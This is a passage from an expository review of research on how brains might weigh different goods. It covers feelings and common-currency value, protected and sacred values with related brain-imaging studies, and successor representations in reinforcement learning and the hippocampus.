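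The estimate based on taste could be what Cabanac calls pleasure. The model shows how a brain could combine needs, but it doesn't show that the brain uses feelings to do so, because the arithmetic would work equally well in an animal that felt nothing.

### Bodily signals as one input

In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that feelings help people evaluate options but are only part of an option's value. When someone considers an option similar to one that turned out badly before, their heart may beat faster or their palms may sweat, or the brain may simulate these reactions. Damasio called these signals somatic markers. He thought that the vmPFC links them to options, so he expected people with damage there to understand the facts but still choose badly.

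The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a card and make money overall. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks and start to sweat slightly before drawing from the $100 decks. People with vmPFC damage often stay with the $100 decks and do not sweat before drawing from them.

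Researchers dispute what these results mean. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. These players may have relied on that knowledge instead of on bodily signals. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that people with vmPFC damage played normally when the large losses in the risky decks came early. In the usual version, those decks begin with a run of wins, so the damage may make it harder to abandon an early preference. Results from the task are thus weak evidence that people need somatic markers to choose well.

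### Feelings without a common currency

Shenhav gives feelings a larger role in *The affective gradient hypothesis* (2024). In this account, every situation a person experiences, remembers or imagines comes with affect, meaning feelings that vary in valence (how good or bad they are), arousal (how activating they are) and perhaps other ways. People act to reach situations that would feel better and avoid those that would feel worse, and the outcomes that come to mind most vividly influence their actions most.

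Someone writing a grant application might imagine the satisfaction of submitting it, the distress of missing the deadline and the enjoyment of lunch. Each feeling favours some actions and discourages others, and the brain doesn't need to calculate a total value for "grant" and "lunch". The theory also offers an explanation of where goals come from. People keep working on a task as long as stopping would feel worse, and switch when the feelings attached to something else become stronger.

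The three proposals make different predictions about a person who knows all the facts but has no feelings. Damasio's account implies that this person would often choose badly but could still reason their way to a decision. Cabanac's implies that they could not weigh the cold against the game. Shenhav's implies that they would have no motive to stay or leave, although reflexes and some habits might survive. Shenhav leaves open how much other behaviour could continue without affect.

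Cabanac's theory and Shenhav's also suggest different patterns of regret. Suppose someone chooses a holiday worth 6 to them over one worth 5, and later one worth 9 over one worth 8. If the brain compares totals, they should regret both choices about equally, because the chosen holiday is worth 1 more each time. Shenhav argues that if people can't compare feelings directly, regret may depend on how good each option is, so giving up the holiday worth 8 could hurt more than giving up the one worth 5. If Shenhav is right, brain signals that seem to track the difference between two values should turn out to reflect the separate options, or people's confidence in their choice.

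Shenhav accepts that the brain could combine feelings into one measure but argues that it does not have to. Yet if hunger pushes someone towards lunch and worry pushes them towards writing, one feeling has to outweigh the other. If the feelings compete by strength when the brain selects an action, they share a unit at that point, which may be enough for a common currency in Sripada's sense. Shenhav's theory is also hard to test because its definition of affect includes brief and almost neutral feelings. The clearest evidence against it would be a deliberate choice that people make reliably even though the options produce no detectable difference in anticipated feeling.

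A bigger problem for Cabanac is that affect has several dimensions. Elation and serenity are both pleasant, but people differ in which they prefer. Outrage at certain trades also does not seem to be just a low level of pleasure. Pleasure could still be a single scale, but the brain would first have to combine these dimensions, and Cabanac's experiments do not show how.

### Liking a set of goods and choosing from it

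The appraisal signals in EEG recordings may reflect feelings about the options. In *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice*, Shenhav and Karmarkar (2019) scanned 27 people as they looked at sets of four products. On some trials, participants judged how much they liked the whole set, and on others they chose their favourite product. After the scan, they did the other task for each set, so the researchers also knew how much participants liked the sets they had chosen from.

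Activity in a network that included the ventral striatum and the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, in the upper part of what researchers often call the vmPFC, rose with how much people liked the set. This increase was about the same whether they were judging the set or choosing from it. Another network, which included the medial OFC, was more active when people were choosing, but its activity also rose with liking, so the two networks' roles overlapped. The separation was clearer when the researchers analysed the two frontal areas together. Activity in the pregenual area then varied with liking and the certainty of the decision, while activity in the medial OFC varied only with the task.

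This fits Frömer and colleagues' suggestion that the brain appraises a set of goods automatically, even during a choice. However, participants saw the products for three seconds before they learned which task to do. They may have started judging the set in case they had to rate it, so the liking signal was not necessarily automatic. The medial OFC also carried no detectable signal for the difference in value between the products. Its greater activity during choice could reflect comparison, or something else that choosing requires, such as recalling past experiences with similar products.

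### How mood changes valuation

If feelings contribute to value, a change of mood should alter how much people value a reward, even when the mood has nothing to do with the reward. Eldar and Niv tested this in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (2015) with 56 people who learned which slot machines were most likely to pay 25 cents. Each person then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune before learning about a new set of machines. On a scale from −5 to 5, mood rose by an average of 0.38 among winners and fell by an average of 0.97 among losers.

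Finally, people chose between old and new machines that had similar odds of paying out. Among those who had reported that their moods tended to be unstable, people who won the draw preferred the machines introduced after it, and people who lost preferred the machines from before it. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The draw did not change people's estimates of how often the machines paid out, so it seems to have changed how good the rewards felt. Responses to reward in the striatum changed in the same direction as the choices.

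Eldar and Niv explain the bias with a model in which

perceived reward = actual reward × f^mood,

where mood runs from −1 to 1. If f is 1.2 and mood is 0.5, a reward of 10 feels like about 11. The person learns to expect 11, so when their mood returns to neutral the same reward is disappointing. Their mood then falls, and rewards feel worse than they are. In simulations, this loop made mood swing up and down even though the reward never changed.

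The effect on choices barely reached statistical significance in each of the two groups Eldar and Niv tested, and later results vary. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* reports that a similar draw changed people's mood but not how well they learned, although differences in preference appeared one and two days later. In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, good mood influenced learning in people taking a common type of antidepressant.

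Mood can also change choices without changing what people learn. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, shifted people's mood by varying the difficulty of quiz questions and sometimes telling them that wrong answers were correct. Between questions, participants decided whether to accept an unrelated challenge, in which they won money if they squeezed a handgrip with the right force and lost money if they failed. The researchers described the value of accepting as

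w_gain × p × gain − w_loss × (1 − p) × loss,

where p is the chance of success. Suppose p is 0.5, the gain is €4 and the loss is €3. With weights of 1 for gains and 1.5 for losses, accepting is worth −0.25. If a better mood changes the weights to 1.1 and 1.3, it is worth +0.25, so the person becomes more likely to accept.

Brain scans of 23 people fitted this account. Before a choice, vmPFC activity tended to be higher in good moods, and higher activity went with a greater weight on gains. Activity in the anterior insula tended to be higher in bad moods and went with a greater weight on losses. Acceptance rose by about 4 percentage points between the lowest and highest moods, as estimated from activity in the two regions, and by about 15 points when the decision was close. Vinckier and colleagues inferred mood from the quiz feedback, using a model based on another group's ratings, because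 asking people about their mood in the scanner might have influenced their choices. *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback on mood state* found a similar pattern in 30 people with electrodes in their brains.

These findings support the idea that feelings influence value by changing attribute weights. They don't show that feelings are the only source of value, since the sizes of the gain and loss and the chance of success also affected the choices. The vmPFC and insula carried partly separate information about mood, so good and bad mood may be two dimensions rather than opposite ends of one.

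### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has raised a more direct objection to pleasure as the common currency. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum still lick their lips when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, as rats do when they enjoy a taste. But they make no effort to get food and will starve unless fed. Rodents with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food without showing more signs of enjoying it. Berridge concludes that liking a reward and wanting it depend on partly different brain systems. Drug addiction may separate wanting from liking in people, who can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

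If people chose whatever gave them the most pleasure, how much they want something should depend on how much they like it. But someone may take a drug they no longer enjoy. Cabanac replies that a long-term addict may take it to escape the discomfort of withdrawal, and Shenhav adds that an unsatisfied craving feels bad in itself. These explanations work less well for rats without dopamine, which still seem to enjoy sugar but do not seek food. A defender of the pleasure view could say that these rats no longer anticipate the pleasure, or that anticipating it no longer moves them to act. Only the first of these defenses is compatible with the idea that expected pleasure is enough to drive choice.

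Cabanac's climate chamber experiment could help test this in people. Someone who enjoys a video game usually also wants to keep playing, so the original experiment could not separate liking from wanting. Researchers could repeat it after giving participants a drug that increases dopamine activity. If people stayed in the cold longer but gave the game and the cold the same ratings as before, their choices would not follow the sum of their pleasures.

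## Why do people refuse to trade some values for money?

Many people refuse to name a price for their vote, their child or a holy place, and the question itself may anger them, whereas the people in Cabanac's climate chamber weighed a video game against the cold without objecting. These refusals are hard to reconcile with the idea of a common currency, because on a single scale enough money should outweigh anything of finite worth.

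In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used that term for values that people resist trading, especially for money. They proposed that these values come from rules about what one may do, not from how good or bad the outcomes are. One sign is that quantity often matters little. Baron and Leshner (2000) explain in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would not affect any forest.

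Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, write of sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important. They distinguish three kinds of trade-off:

- A routine trade-off sets money against ordinary goods, such as a house.
- A taboo trade-off sets money or another everyday good against a sacred value.
- A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when doctors can save only one of two patients.

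Tetlock and colleagues argue that in a taboo trade-off, making the comparison is itself damaging. For example, working out what a friendship is worth in dollars makes someone a worse friend, whatever the answer. A university may find it hard to weigh teaching against research, but that comparison isn't taboo, and nobody is ashamed to make it.

### Trade-offs that make people angry

Tetlock and colleagues first questioned students from political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged routine purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians felt little outrage at either kind, so what people hold sacred depends partly on their group.

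The students also rated their willingness to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals, willingness averaged 4.35 if they answered before judging the purchases and 5.68 if they answered afterwards. Conservatives showed a similar rise. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, in which people feel tainted after merely thinking about a taboo trade-off and so reaffirm their values. They acknowledge that the list of purchases may simply have made the threat seem more real.

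In a second experiment, 228 people each read one version of a story about a hospital administrator. In the taboo versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. In the tragic versions, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The table shows how much outrage people felt towards him.

| The administrator's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
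|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saved the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saved one of two boys (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time when weighing a life against money, but better of him if he did so when weighing one life against another. This gives people a reason to avoid weighing lives against money, or to hide that they do it, even if their brains could make the comparison. Someone who saves the boy after concluding that he is worth more than $1 million still angers people more than someone who never made the calculation.

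### Peace deals with added money

The students judged imaginary cases that mostly had little to do with their own lives. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead surveyed people about a conflict they were living through: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

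Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but only some considered the disputed issue sacred, which the researchers defined as rejecting any trade, however much it would benefit their people. By this definition, 46% of settlers considered the issue of giving up land sacred, and roughly 80% of refugees considered the right to return to their former homes in Israel sacred.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment, settlers saw a basic version in which Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, absorb no refugees and live beside a Palestinian state. A sweetened version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A symbolic version left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. Israel would absorb no refugees in any version, so this concession changed little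 in practice.

The sweetener reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who did not hold the issue sacred, as economists would expect, but increased both among those who did. It also increased both among refugees with sacred values.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. When a deal included one from Israel, the odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so confidence is unlikely to explain the change.

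A simple common currency cannot produce the reaction to the sweetener. If people add up what a deal is worth to them, then

value of sweetened deal = value of basic deal + value of sweetener,

and the sweetened deal should never be worse. A defender can subtract a further term for the insult of being offered a bribe. That fits money better than it fits two of the six sweeteners, which promised a life of peace and prosperity. The extra term also explains nothing unless researchers measure the insult separately from the opposition it is supposed to cause.

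The experiments have limits. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm a predicted effect. The researchers could not randomly assign people to hold a value sacred, so people who held one sacred may also have trusted the other side less and suspected a trap in a generous offer.

Surveys of whole populations can give more hopeful results. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both valued 55 of 256 possible deals above the status quo. The deals both sides liked best combined practical gains, such as freedom of movement, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. But a population can favour a deal on average even if some of its members reject every trade.

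### Four explanations for a refusal

Someone who refuses to trade a value for money might give that value a very large weight. Suppose betraying a friend is as bad for this person as losing $10 million. They will refuse to do it for $1 million, but they should accept $20 million. They should also accept $1 million for an act with a 1% chance of betraying the friend, because that risk is as bad for them as losing $100,000.

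If a value had infinite weight, no amount of money could compensate for losing it, but Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues question whether infinite utility is coherent. A 1% chance of an infinite loss would be as bad as a certain one, and a person who gave two values infinite weight would have no way to choose between them when they conflict.

A strict priority ordering can represent this refusal without using infinite numbers. The person compares options on the sacred value first and considers money only to break a tie. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

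A third possibility is that people follow a rule that removes some options before they value any of them. Someone who refuses to betray friends would reject an offer of money to do so without considering what it is worth, just as someone using elimination by aspects rejects a flat that is over budget without weighing its good features.

Finally, a refusal can be a signal. A negotiator may call land sacred to get a better price, and a friend who turns down money shows others that they are loyal. The explanations predict different behaviour:

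| Explanation | A larger payment | A tiny risk to the value | Two sacred values in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large weight | Eventually succeeds | Has a price | The person accepts the smaller loss |
| Strict priority | Never succeeds | Outweighs any payment | The person needs a further ranking |
| Rule that removes options | Never succeeds | May not count as breaking the rule | The rule may remove every option |
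| Signal | May cause more offence | Matters if others would notice | The person can choose without seeming disloyal |

These explanations can also combine. A community might punish people who sell their votes, for example, until its members follow the rule without thinking about who is watching.

### A priority that no single number can express

Giving one attribute strict priority over another is different from giving it a very large weight. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that if both attributes vary continuously, no utility function can represent such a lexicographic ordering, which means that no assignment of real numbers to the options always gives better options higher numbers.

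Suppose each option has a level of honour, h, and a sum of money, and honour always comes first. For every level of honour, compare an option that pays $0 with one that pays $1. The second is better, so its utility, u, must be higher. But any option with more honour, h′, is better than both, even if it pays nothing. So

u(h, $0) < u(h, $1) < u(h′, $0) < u(h′, $1).

Each level of honour therefore has its own gap between two utilities, and the gaps never overlap. Every gap on the number line contains at least one fraction, such as 1/2 or 17/5, so we can pick a different fraction for each level of honour. But Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that a continuous range has more levels than there are fractions, so the utility function cannot exist.

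The theorem applies equally to a machine whose designers want one goal to take absolute priority, but it says less about brains than it seems to. A brain can tell apart only a limited number of levels. If it distinguishes 10 levels of honour and 100 levels of money, numbered from 0 to 99, the formula

value = 100 × honour level + money level

puts honour first every time. An option with honour 3 and no money scores 300, which beats honour 2 with the most money possible (299). With limited precision, strict priority becomes a large weight after all, and a common currency can accommodate it.

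The drawback is that the scale now needs 1,000 distinct values, and a noisy signal would blur the small differences between one sum of money and the next. A brain that kept honour and money separate would need to distinguish only 10 levels of honour and 100 of money.

### Brain scans of values people would not sell

If a sacred value is just a very large value, brain regions whose activity rises with value should respond to it strongly. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) tested this by scanning 32 people as they read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". They then chose between opposites, such as believing and not believing in God.

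After the scan, participants learned that they could sell their answers. For each one, they could name a price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell, and a roll of dice determined whether the sale went through. Anyone who sold an answer had to sign a document stating the opposite. On average, participants, including 11 who did the task outside the scanner, offered 59% of their answers for sale. Most prices were the $1 minimum.

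Berns and colleagues treated the answers that people refused to sell as sacred. Statements about these answers had produced more activity than statements about answers people would sell in two areas, the left temporoparietal junction, on the side of the brain towards the back, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, in the lower frontal lobe. Earlier research had linked these areas to moral judgment and to retrieving rules and meanings. Parts of the parietal cortex were more active for the answers people would sell. Activity in the OFC, vmPFC and striatum showed no detectable difference.

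Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules instead of calculating their utility. The participants' answers fit this account. When 28 of the scanned participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, 96% of their sacred answers were unchanged. They said they had chosen by right and wrong for 73% of the sacred answers, compared with 28% of the others.

The scans are weaker evidence. An area that retrieves rules may also be active for other reasons, although the difference in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex remained when the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts. The lack of a difference in the vmPFC is also hard to interpret, because people were only reading the statements and were not using them toward any goal. Smith and colleagues did find value signals in people who were only looking at faces and money, but failing to detect a signal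 does not show that it was absent.

The auction also offered much less than it seemed to. Berns and colleagues paid each person the average over all their answers, sold and unsold, so with 62 answers, selling one more for $100 would have added only about $1.60 to the payment. Someone who refused may have had a price far above anything the experiment offered. Berns and colleagues reply that few people named prices near $100, so a higher limit would have changed little. That is a reasonable argument about people who named a price, but it doesn't show that those who refused to name one would also have refused a larger offer.

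### Supporters of militant groups

Two later experiments in Barcelona studied people who said they might fight for their values. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, surveyed 535 young men of Moroccan origin and scanned 38 who had expressed willingness to support or use violence for jihadist causes. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned 30 Pakistani men who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. In both experiments, the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various issues, some of which they would trade for material benefits and some of which they would not.

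The results conflict. Pretus and colleagues found more activity for sacred values in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the ventrolateral area that Berns and colleagues identified. Hamid and colleagues found less activity for sacred values in the inferior frontal gyrus, the dlPFC and the parietal cortex. They interpret this as a sign that participants weighed costs and benefits less, and suggest that their results differ from Berns and colleagues' because their participants were rating values and not just reading about them. But the men in Pretus and colleagues' experiment, which also took place in Barcelona, were rating values too.

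A difference in commitment may explain more. The Lashkar-et-Taiba supporters gave their sacred values an average of 6.6 out of 7 and answered faster about them than about other values, while the Moroccan men averaged 4.7 before their scan. An almost automatic answer may need little activity in brain areas that handle difficult decisions. Hamid and colleagues adjusted for response times, but that may not remove every difference in difficulty.

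Hamid and colleagues also found that vmPFC activity rose with the men's willingness to fight for sacred values, which seems inconsistent with the idea that sacred values bypass valuation. The men may have followed a rule about what they would never give up, but still used valuation to decide how far they would go to defend it. This evidence is weak because the men's ratings of their willingness to fight varied little for sacred values, and the relationship was not significantly stronger for sacred values than for others.

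In both experiments, other people affected how willing the men said they were to fight for their values. Hamid and colleagues told participants that Barcelona's Pakistani community was less willing to fight than they were, and the men then lowered their ratings for both sacred and other values. Pretus and colleagues had half of the participants play an online ball game in which the other players had Spanish names and almost never threw them the ball. These men became more willing to fight for values they had not held sacred, and activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus for those values was closer to that for sacred ones. However, they were not detectably more likely than the other men to start refusing trades.

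Both experiments included only people with militant sympathies, so the results may not apply to sacred values in general. Both also measured what the men said they would do rather than what they did. Hamid and colleagues argue that the brain differences rule out posturing, but someone making a well-rehearsed boast might also answer quickly and with little deliberation.

### How firm are the refusals?

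Baron and Leshner suspected that many people declare a value absolute because they have not thought of exceptions. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. The students called 57% of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked for benefits that might justify these actions, students could think of some about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

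In a later experiment with 63 people, the share of actions they called unacceptable whatever the benefits fell from 48% to 34% for actions they had to find exceptions to. For the other actions, used as a comparison, the share barely changed, from 46% to 47%. The instructions hinted that exceptions might exist, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

People had first refused any trade in 51 cases. In 20 of these, they justified an exception by saving more of the same thing, such as sacrificing one species to save several others. They named a different kind of benefit in only nine. Trading one species for others requires no exchange rate between species and money, so most of these exceptions are poor evidence for a common currency.

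Baron and Leshner also found that refusals became less common when the harm was smaller or less likely. A person may say that no sum is worth a life and still cross a busy road to collect $1,000. This is a serious problem for strict priority of life over money, which implies that even a tiny risk to life should outweigh the $1,000. A very large but finite weight on life easily explains the behaviour. So does a rule against killing, if people don't think of crossing the road as killing.

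How a trade is described can matter as much as its content. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. The hospital administrator, for example, might say that the $1 million would save other patients. Rewording a trade could change how people apply a rule, because they have to decide whether the rule covers the case, but it would not change a fixed weight or priority unless it also gave them new facts.

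But strong values do not always change in this way. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people made choices about environmental problems, which researchers described in terms of either good or bad outcomes. The description strongly affected the choices of people with few protected values, but not those of people with strong ones. Insensitivity to quantity is also less certain than it first seemed. According to *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, whether people with protected values are insensitive to quantity depends on how researchers measure their preferences.

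Signalling is a good explanation for the anger at the administrator and for the sweeteners that backfired, since accepting money can look like betrayal. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because Baron and Spranca found that refusals still went with anger and a sense of moral obligation when people had no way to tell the experimenters which values they were answering about. But these people could still have been trying to prove something to themselves.

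The evidence best fits the view that people learn rules from their communities and apply them with exceptions. Researchers could test this against the view that people put a very large weight on avoiding harm by offering them money, in private, for acts that carry different risks of harm. If people use a large weight, someone who wants $10,000 to accept a 1% risk should want about $1,000 to accept a 0.1% risk. If they follow a rule with an exception for remote risks, they should refuse every offer above some level of risk and ask for almost nothing below it.

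## How can predictions be stored separately from what they are worth?

When a thirsty animal becomes hungry, the value of food changes but the route to it doesn't. A brain that had learned one total value for each route would have to correct all of those totals, whereas a brain that stored its predictions of where each route leads separately from the value of each outcome would only have to update the outcome values. The successor representation, a method from reinforcement learning, stores how often an agent expects to visit each future state, such as a place in a maze, separately from what that state is worth.

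### Between a full model and a stored value

Reinforcement learning algorithms traditionally fall into two classes. A model-based algorithm learns which state follows which and how rewarding each state is, then plans by working through possible futures before it acts. A model-free algorithm learns from experience how much reward to expect, stores that estimate, and looks it up when it has to choose. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *Predictive representations*. Planning adapts well to change but takes a lot of computation. Looking up an estimate is fast, but one change in the world can make many stored estimates wrong.

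Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which lies between the two. The agent doesn't simulate the future step by step, but it doesn't reduce the future to one number either. For every state, it stores the expected number of visits to each state from there on, and visits count for less the later they come:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

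V = Mr

T is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's current policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a visit counts for each step of delay. I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which counts the visit to the current state. The inverse, marked by ⁻¹, sums the infinite series in one calculation. M is the successor representation, r lists the reward in each state, and V lists the resulting values.

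Take a path from A to B to C that ends after C, with a discount factor of 0.5. M is then:

| Current state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rewards in A, B and C are 0, 2 and 8, the value of A is 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3. If C loses its reward, the value of A falls to 1. The agent only has to learn that the reward in C is now 0, because the expected visits have not changed.

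A model-free learner that discovers that C is empty would still value A at 3 and B at 6. It would have to walk from B to C again to correct B's value to 2, and then from A to B to correct A's value to 1.

An agent can learn M without ever storing T. When it moves from A to B, it can compute the row for A by halving the row it already has for B (0, 1, 0.5) and adding 1 for the current visit to A. In practice, it would adjust the row for A a little on each trip. Model-free algorithms learn values from prediction errors in the same way, but here there is a separate error for each state. Researchers have often assumed that people learn such predictions this way, though *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* describes how people actually learn them as an open question.

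The drawback is the size of the table. With 1,000 states, a model-free learner can store 1,000 values, but M has a million entries.

### Predicting water and food instead of places

An animal may not need to predict every place it will pass through if it cares only about what it will find there. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced visits to states with features, which are measurable properties of what happens, such as the amount of water or food. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of these features:

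reward = φ · w

value = ψ · w

Here φ lists the features the agent meets at one step, and w lists how much it currently wants each one. The successor features, ψ, are the expected totals of the features from now on, with later ones discounted. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose B gives one unit of water and C one unit of food. From A, the successor features are 0.5 for water and 0.25 for food. A hungry animal might have weights of 2 for water and 8 for food, so the value of A is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3. If it becomes thirsty and the weights switch to 8 for water and 2 for food, the value rises to 4.5, although the animal has learned nothing new about the path.

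With 1,000 states, each state now needs two predictions instead of 1,000. One prediction works like the value function of an animal that wants only water, and the other like that of an animal that wants only food. *Reward Bases* develops the related idea of a separate value function for each type of reward.

### Combining old policies

New weights change the value of a path, and they may also make a different path the best one. An animal that has learned one policy for finding food and another for finding water may do badly with either when it needs both. Barreto and colleagues address this with generalized policy improvement. For each possible next action, the agent calculates the value of taking it and then following each of its old policies. It takes the action with the highest value under any of these policies, then repeats this at the next step.

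The table shows an invented animal at a fork in a path that now gives water and food a weight of 5 each.

| Next action | Policy afterwards | Water | Food | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Seek food | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Left | Seek water | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Right | Seek food | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Right | Seek water | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Under the policy for food, the animal goes left and earns 4.5, while under the policy for water it goes right and earns 5. It does better by turning right and then looking for food, a combination it has never practised.

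Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent that chooses this way does at least as well as it would with any of its old policies, provided that its predictions are accurate. If the predictions are off by up to ε, the agent could do worse than its best old policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, errors of 0.1 could leave it up to 0.4 worse off. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible behaviour, because the agent can miss an excellent route if reaching it takes several steps in a row that none of its old policies would take.

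The researchers tested the method on simulated agents that collected objects in four rooms. The rewards for three kinds of object changed over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features collected more than twice as much reward on average as agents that reused old policies by an earlier method, which collected about twice as much as ordinary learners. In another test, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. But the researchers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it was already predicting what it would need for the new tasks.

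### Place cells as predictions

Some evidence that brains store such predictions comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposes that a place cell's activity shows how strongly the animal's current location predicts a visit to the cell's preferred location.

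On the path from A to C, a cell that responds most strongly at C should respond with a strength of 0.25 at A, 0.5 at B and 1 at C. It would therefore begin to fire before the animal reached C. If an animal usually travels in one direction, its place fields (the areas in which each cell fires) should be lopsided. *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* notes that place fields stretch along commonly travelled directions. They also follow the layout of the space, as they should if they encode predictions, because two spots on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but many steps apart.

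Place fields also cluster around rewarded locations. The successor representation can explain this without assuming that the hippocampus mixes predictions with worth, because animals visit rewarding places more often and so more of their predictions lead there.

These matches support the idea that the hippocampus predicts where an animal will go. They don't show that the brain multiplies these predictions by current rewards to get values, which is the step in the theory that matters most for a common currency. Researchers also disagree about which brain region holds the predictions. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* places them in the subiculum, which receives signals from the hippocampus. On this account, place cells represent the animal's current state, and the subiculum turns their activity into successor features. Simulations using the paths of real rodents produced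 activity closely resembling recordings from the subiculum.

### When the route changes instead of the reward

The successor representation adapts easily to a change in reward, but not to a change in route. Suppose B now leads to an empty place, D, instead of C. Once a model-based planner discovers this, it changes its entry for B and calculates that A is now worth 1. An agent that relies on M still expects 0.25 visits to C from A, so it keeps valuing A at 3 until it has travelled from A again or updated M by some other means.

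Researchers used this difference to test people in 2017. In the first of two experiments, 58 people played 20 short games in which they learned two three-picture sequences, one of which led to a larger reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places, and in others the middle pictures led to the opposite endings. Both changes reversed which starting picture was better, but participants did not see the starting pictures again until they were asked which they preferred.

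A purely model-free learner would not adapt when the rewards moved or the route changed, while a full planner would adapt equally well to both. People's preferences shifted after both changes, but more after the rewards moved. They also took longer to answer after the route changed. This pattern fits a mixture of stored predictions and slower planning, but neither alone.

The second experiment used a third kind of change to test whether people are simply worse at learning new routes than new rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and the researchers included the 88 who learned the task well enough. In one condition, a large reward appeared in a room that participants had learned to avoid. The routes stayed the same, but collecting the reward required a different choice in the middle of the castle.

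Suppose that in the earlier example B leads to either C or D, and the agent has learned always to choose C. If D gains a reward of 20, going there would make A worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 6. But the agent's expected number of visits to D from A is zero, so it still values A at 3. This happens because M describes the future under only one policy, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes explicit.

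People in the castle had the same difficulty. Their odds of switching to the better starting choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary reward change as after a route change, and about 1.9 times as high as after a reward change that called for a new policy. Switching did not differ detectably between the route and policy conditions. This is good evidence that poor route learning is not the whole explanation, because participants in the policy condition only had to learn about a reward.

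*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, published in October 2026, tested the three kinds of change again with 130 low-risk drinkers. It compared versions of the successor representation with alternatives, including a planner that updates rewards three times as fast as routes. Like the successor representation, such a planner could adapt better to new rewards than to new routes, so experiments need the policy condition to tell the two apart.

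*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the theory to latent learning, in which animals explore a maze without reward and later use what they learned to find food. The dependence on policy may matter here too, because two animals that explored the same maze differently would store different predictions.

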